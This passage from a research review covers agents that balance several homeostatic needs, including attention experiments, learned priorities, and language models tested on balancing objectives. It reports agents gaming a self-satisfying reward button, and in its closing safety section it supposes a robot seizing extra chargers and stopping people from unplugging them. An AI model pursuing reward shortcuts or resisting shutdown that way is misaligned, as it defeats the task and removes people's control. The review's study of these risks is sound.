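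The proposed reason is that disagreement between the learners makes the agent explore. Suppose an agent has found a pool but no food. As it gets hungrier, its food learner gains influence and may draw it away from the pool, so it visits new places and may find fruit. A single network that has learned to stay by the pool may leave only when its program makes it take a random action. Researchers could test this by training the single network on the modular agent's recorded experience. If the network then learned as well as the modular agent, exploration would account for the difference.

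The report predicts that the advantage will grow with the number of needs, because a single learner, like Humphrys's, must then handle many more combinations of states.

However, splitting the reward into one for each need changes the total unless *m* is 1. When *m* is greater than 1, the reward for water depends on hunger, so rewards that each depend on a single need can't add up to the combined reward. The designer would have to find another way to make severe hunger suppress lesser needs.

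### Attention for the most pressing need

Beaudoin and Sloman's nursemaid used a filter to decide which problems to attend to. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler form of selective attention, in which an agent monitors its own needs.

Their agent forages on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, two with food and two with water. Its food and water levels start at 5 and fall by one at each step, and it dies if either reaches 0. A third need, suffocation, gets worse while the agent stands on water but can't kill it. A fourth signal carries no information about any need. A trial counts as a success if the agent survives for 60 steps.

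The agent reads the level of each need through a noisy signal, and has a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among the signals. One version reads each of the four signals correctly 65 per cent of the time. Another reads the signal for whichever need it believes is most pressing correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the other three about 57 per cent. A third version gives the extra accuracy to the least pressing need.

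Over 11 layouts, with 32 runs of 100 trials in each, the agent that spread its attention evenly survived 19.9 per cent of its trials, while the agent that attended to its most pressing need survived 41.4 per cent. Attending to the least pressing need was worse than spreading attention evenly, so uneven attention does not help in itself. Even a planner that knew exactly how the environment worked survived only about 66 per cent of the time, so the task was hard.

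The agent used the sharper signal both to estimate its levels and to plan. When Grimbly and colleagues made it plan as if all the signals were equally accurate, about half of the benefit of shifting attention disappeared. The benefit also depended on whether the needs competed. On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem, always attending to hunger worked just as well as shifting attention. When food and water alternated as the more pressing need, shifting attention raised survival by 23.5 percentage points.

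These results support the idea behind the nursemaid's attention filter, but the agent measures urgency crudely, by the fraction of each level that is missing. Complete suffocation, which does not harm the agent, therefore counts as much as complete starvation. Giving more weight to needs that can kill the agent if unmet might improve survival, but the designer would again have to choose the weights.

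### Priorities learned from a higher goal

A designer can have an agent learn how to weight its needs instead of choosing the weights herself. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with two parts. They first train a controller to act on many different weightings of achievement, energy and safety, and then keep it fixed. A second network learns to set the weights based on the current state, using a single higher goal, such as surviving as long as possible.

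In simulated worlds with fruit trees and batteries, the second network learned to change priorities with the situation. It could put energy first, then switch to achievement when the agent could no longer replenish its energy. The agent did better at the survival task than versions with fixed weights or with the handwritten rules for changing the weights that Liu and colleagues tested.

They call the learned priorities "emotional preferences" but don't claim that the agent feels anything. Their use of the term is closer to Simon's view of emotion as something that redirects an agent from one goal to another.

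The second network can choose only among behaviours that the first controller has learned. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this restriction can reduce performance, and show that there is no loss if one of the available combinations reproduces the best policy.

Like Humphrys's global score, the higher goal contains a decision about weights. If the goal is survival, the agent will value achievement only to the extent that achievement helps it survive. An owner who wants the robot to risk some of its lifespan for useful work has to include that work in the higher goal and decide how much weight to give it.

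### A button that satisfies every need

An agent may also satisfy its needs without doing what they were meant to encourage. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents artificial needs meant to help them learn a task. In one simulated world, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its needs to explore, to grasp something and to open a door grow over time and shrink when it does these things. Its reward for meeting them is the fall in the sum of their squares. Metoyer then gave some agents a button that set all three needs to zero.

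Each need starts at 0.5, so the initial drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Because the drive can't fall below zero, an agent can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it presses the button. Completing the task earns up to 1 more. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of DoorKey and 200 of a second world, and in every one found a way to complete the task that earned more than 0.75. When the button was available, the agent in the best of these solutions pressed it once or twice and still reached the goal. An agent that maximised its reward would therefore have completed the task.

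The trained agents did not. The table shows how many learned to complete it.

| World | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents with the button kept choosing actions almost at random, rather than learning to press it all the time. With seven actions available, an agent that chooses at random presses the button about once every seven steps, which is enough to keep slowly growing needs near zero. In one comparison in DoorKey, 11 of 20 agents learned the task with no artificial needs, but only 1 of 20 learned it with needs and a button that let them trigger a bounded reward themselves.

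With a penalty of 0.1 for each button press, agents again completed the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 agents succeeded. An agent that pressed the button every seventh step for a full DoorKey episode of 640 steps would lose about 9 under the larger penalty, far more than it could earn, and about 0.9 under the smaller one.

Some agents without a button failed in a different way in DoorKey when their needs grew quickly. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved the need to grasp while the other two needs rose to their maximum. They lost reward by doing this, and nine such agents had an average discounted return of −0.94.

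### Language models that stop balancing

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep needs within bounds when a prompt describes the task in words. They ran each test ten times on GPT-4o mini and ten times on Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history, the current levels and a separate reward for each objective, then replied with the amount to consume.

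In the simplest test of homeostasis, each of two models had to keep one randomly changing level near a target. Consuming raised the level, and the model was penalized if the level was more than 10 units above or below the target. Both models usually succeeded. A second test had two such levels, independent of each other, and both models sometimes drove one of them far above its target.

In one of these runs, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within 10 units of their targets for about 40 steps. It then kept consuming for the second need when it should have waited, and that level finished 227 units too high. The penalty at the last step was 2,270, while the reward for consuming was 9. In another run, the model repeatedly raised its consumption by 5 units until it was adding 325 at a time, and the level ended almost 11,000 units above its target.

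A third test had no upper targets. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. Each unit added to a total earned less than the one before, and unequal totals incurred a separate penalty. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku tried several splits and then gave everything to the first total from step 11 on.

| Policy | Final totals | Reward for the units added |
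|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku in this run | 1,076 and 154 | about 254 |
| Ending with equal totals | 615 and 615 | about 337 |

The model would therefore have earned more by balancing, even without the penalty for unequal totals. Performance improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint that balance was necessary, but the failures continued. With the hint, GPT-4o mini finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much better in another run, ending with 659 and 571.

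The models also had trouble managing a single renewable resource similar to the crews' fishery. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much for the resource to recover well. GPT-4o mini often let the stock reach its maximum and then took too little. In one run, it kept repeating a cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their logs but did not calculate how often each failure happened. Some runs succeeded throughout, and many went well for tens of steps before they failed. The study is good evidence that these models can drift into maximising one objective, but it doesn't show how common this is or whether newer models do the same.

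The cause is also uncertain. The models may fall back on maximising when a task goes on for long enough, or they may copy their own earlier answers, which remain in the history. The growing amounts fit both explanations, because a model that adds 5 each time could be maximising or continuing a pattern. An experimenter could test this by showing the model only the current levels, which are enough to choose a sensible action. If it then kept both needs within bounds, copying would be the more likely cause.

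Pihlakas and Pyykkö earlier proposed tests of homeostatic and bounded objectives in gridworlds, where the agent also has to move around. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say further gridworld results may point to weaknesses that language models share with ordinary reinforcement learning programs.

### Scoring the worst-served need more heavily

In the third test, adding a unit to the smaller total earns more reward than adding it to the larger one. When the totals are 154 and 1,076, one more unit earns about 0.65 if it goes to the smaller total and 0.09 if it goes to the larger. Economists call this kind of scoring function concave, because each further unit adds less to the score. Scoring by squared deficits works similarly.

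A weighted sum of the totals themselves does not have this effect, because the best policy gives every unit to the total with the highest weight, even if the difference is slight. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers encourage one-sided behaviour by adding up different rewards in this way when they train language models. They suggest using concave scores instead, but haven't tested this. Their experiment shows that displaying a concave reward in the prompt isn't enough to prevent one-sided behaviour, though training a model on one might work better.

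The designer still has to decide how strongly to favour the worst-served need. Suppose an agent with two needs can end the day with deficits of 6 and 0, or of 5 and 4. The first option has the lower total, but it leaves one need with a larger deficit than either need has in the second.

| Deficits | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 36 | 1,296 | 6 |
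| 5 and 4 | 9 | 41 | 881 | 5 |

The first outcome is better when judged by the sum of the deficits or the sum of their squares, while the second is better when judged by the sum of their fourth powers or by the largest deficit alone. As the exponent rises, the comparison depends more on the largest deficit. Considering only that deficit makes sense if it determines whether the agent survives, but less sense if reducing it slightly means letting another need get much worse.

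### Whether bounded needs are safer

Pihlakas and Pyykkö proposed bounded objectives as safer because they give an agent less incentive to take extreme actions. An agent with a target of exactly 100 units of a resource does worse if it collects 10,000, whereas an agent rewarded for every additional unit always gains by collecting more.

But a bounded target doesn't limit what an agent will do to protect it. A robot that needs to keep its battery at 80 per cent could reduce the risk of a future shortage by taking over a second charger, then a third, and by stopping people from unplugging them. It could do all this without ever charging above 80 per cent. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the robot a reason to use few resources, or include people's needs among those it serves.

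The experiments also show that agents may not pursue a bounded objective well. Keramati and Gutkin's proof applies to an agent that finds the best policy. Metoyer's agents didn't find it, and the language models abandoned sensible behaviour even though this lowered their rewards. A designer therefore can't infer safe behaviour from the objective alone, although these failures don't show that bounded objectives are worse than unbounded ones. Researchers could test the claim about safety by training the same learner on bounded and unbounded versions of a reward and comparing how often it reaches extreme states.

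Such a test would also need to last long enough. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (October 2026), Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues list ten properties they want in an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. One is weighing delays, competing objectives and risks, and revising those trade-offs as conditions change. Others include retaining useful skills and recognising which past actions caused a delayed result. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent showed all ten. The list is their own, and they accept that existing methods may already have some of the properties.

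They also want researchers to test agents over one uninterrupted life. But Grimbly and colleagues ended each trial after 60 steps, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose stopped after 100. Metoyer's agents began every episode with their needs reset to 0.5. Tests like these can't show whether the way an agent meets its needs now would leave it unable to meet them later.
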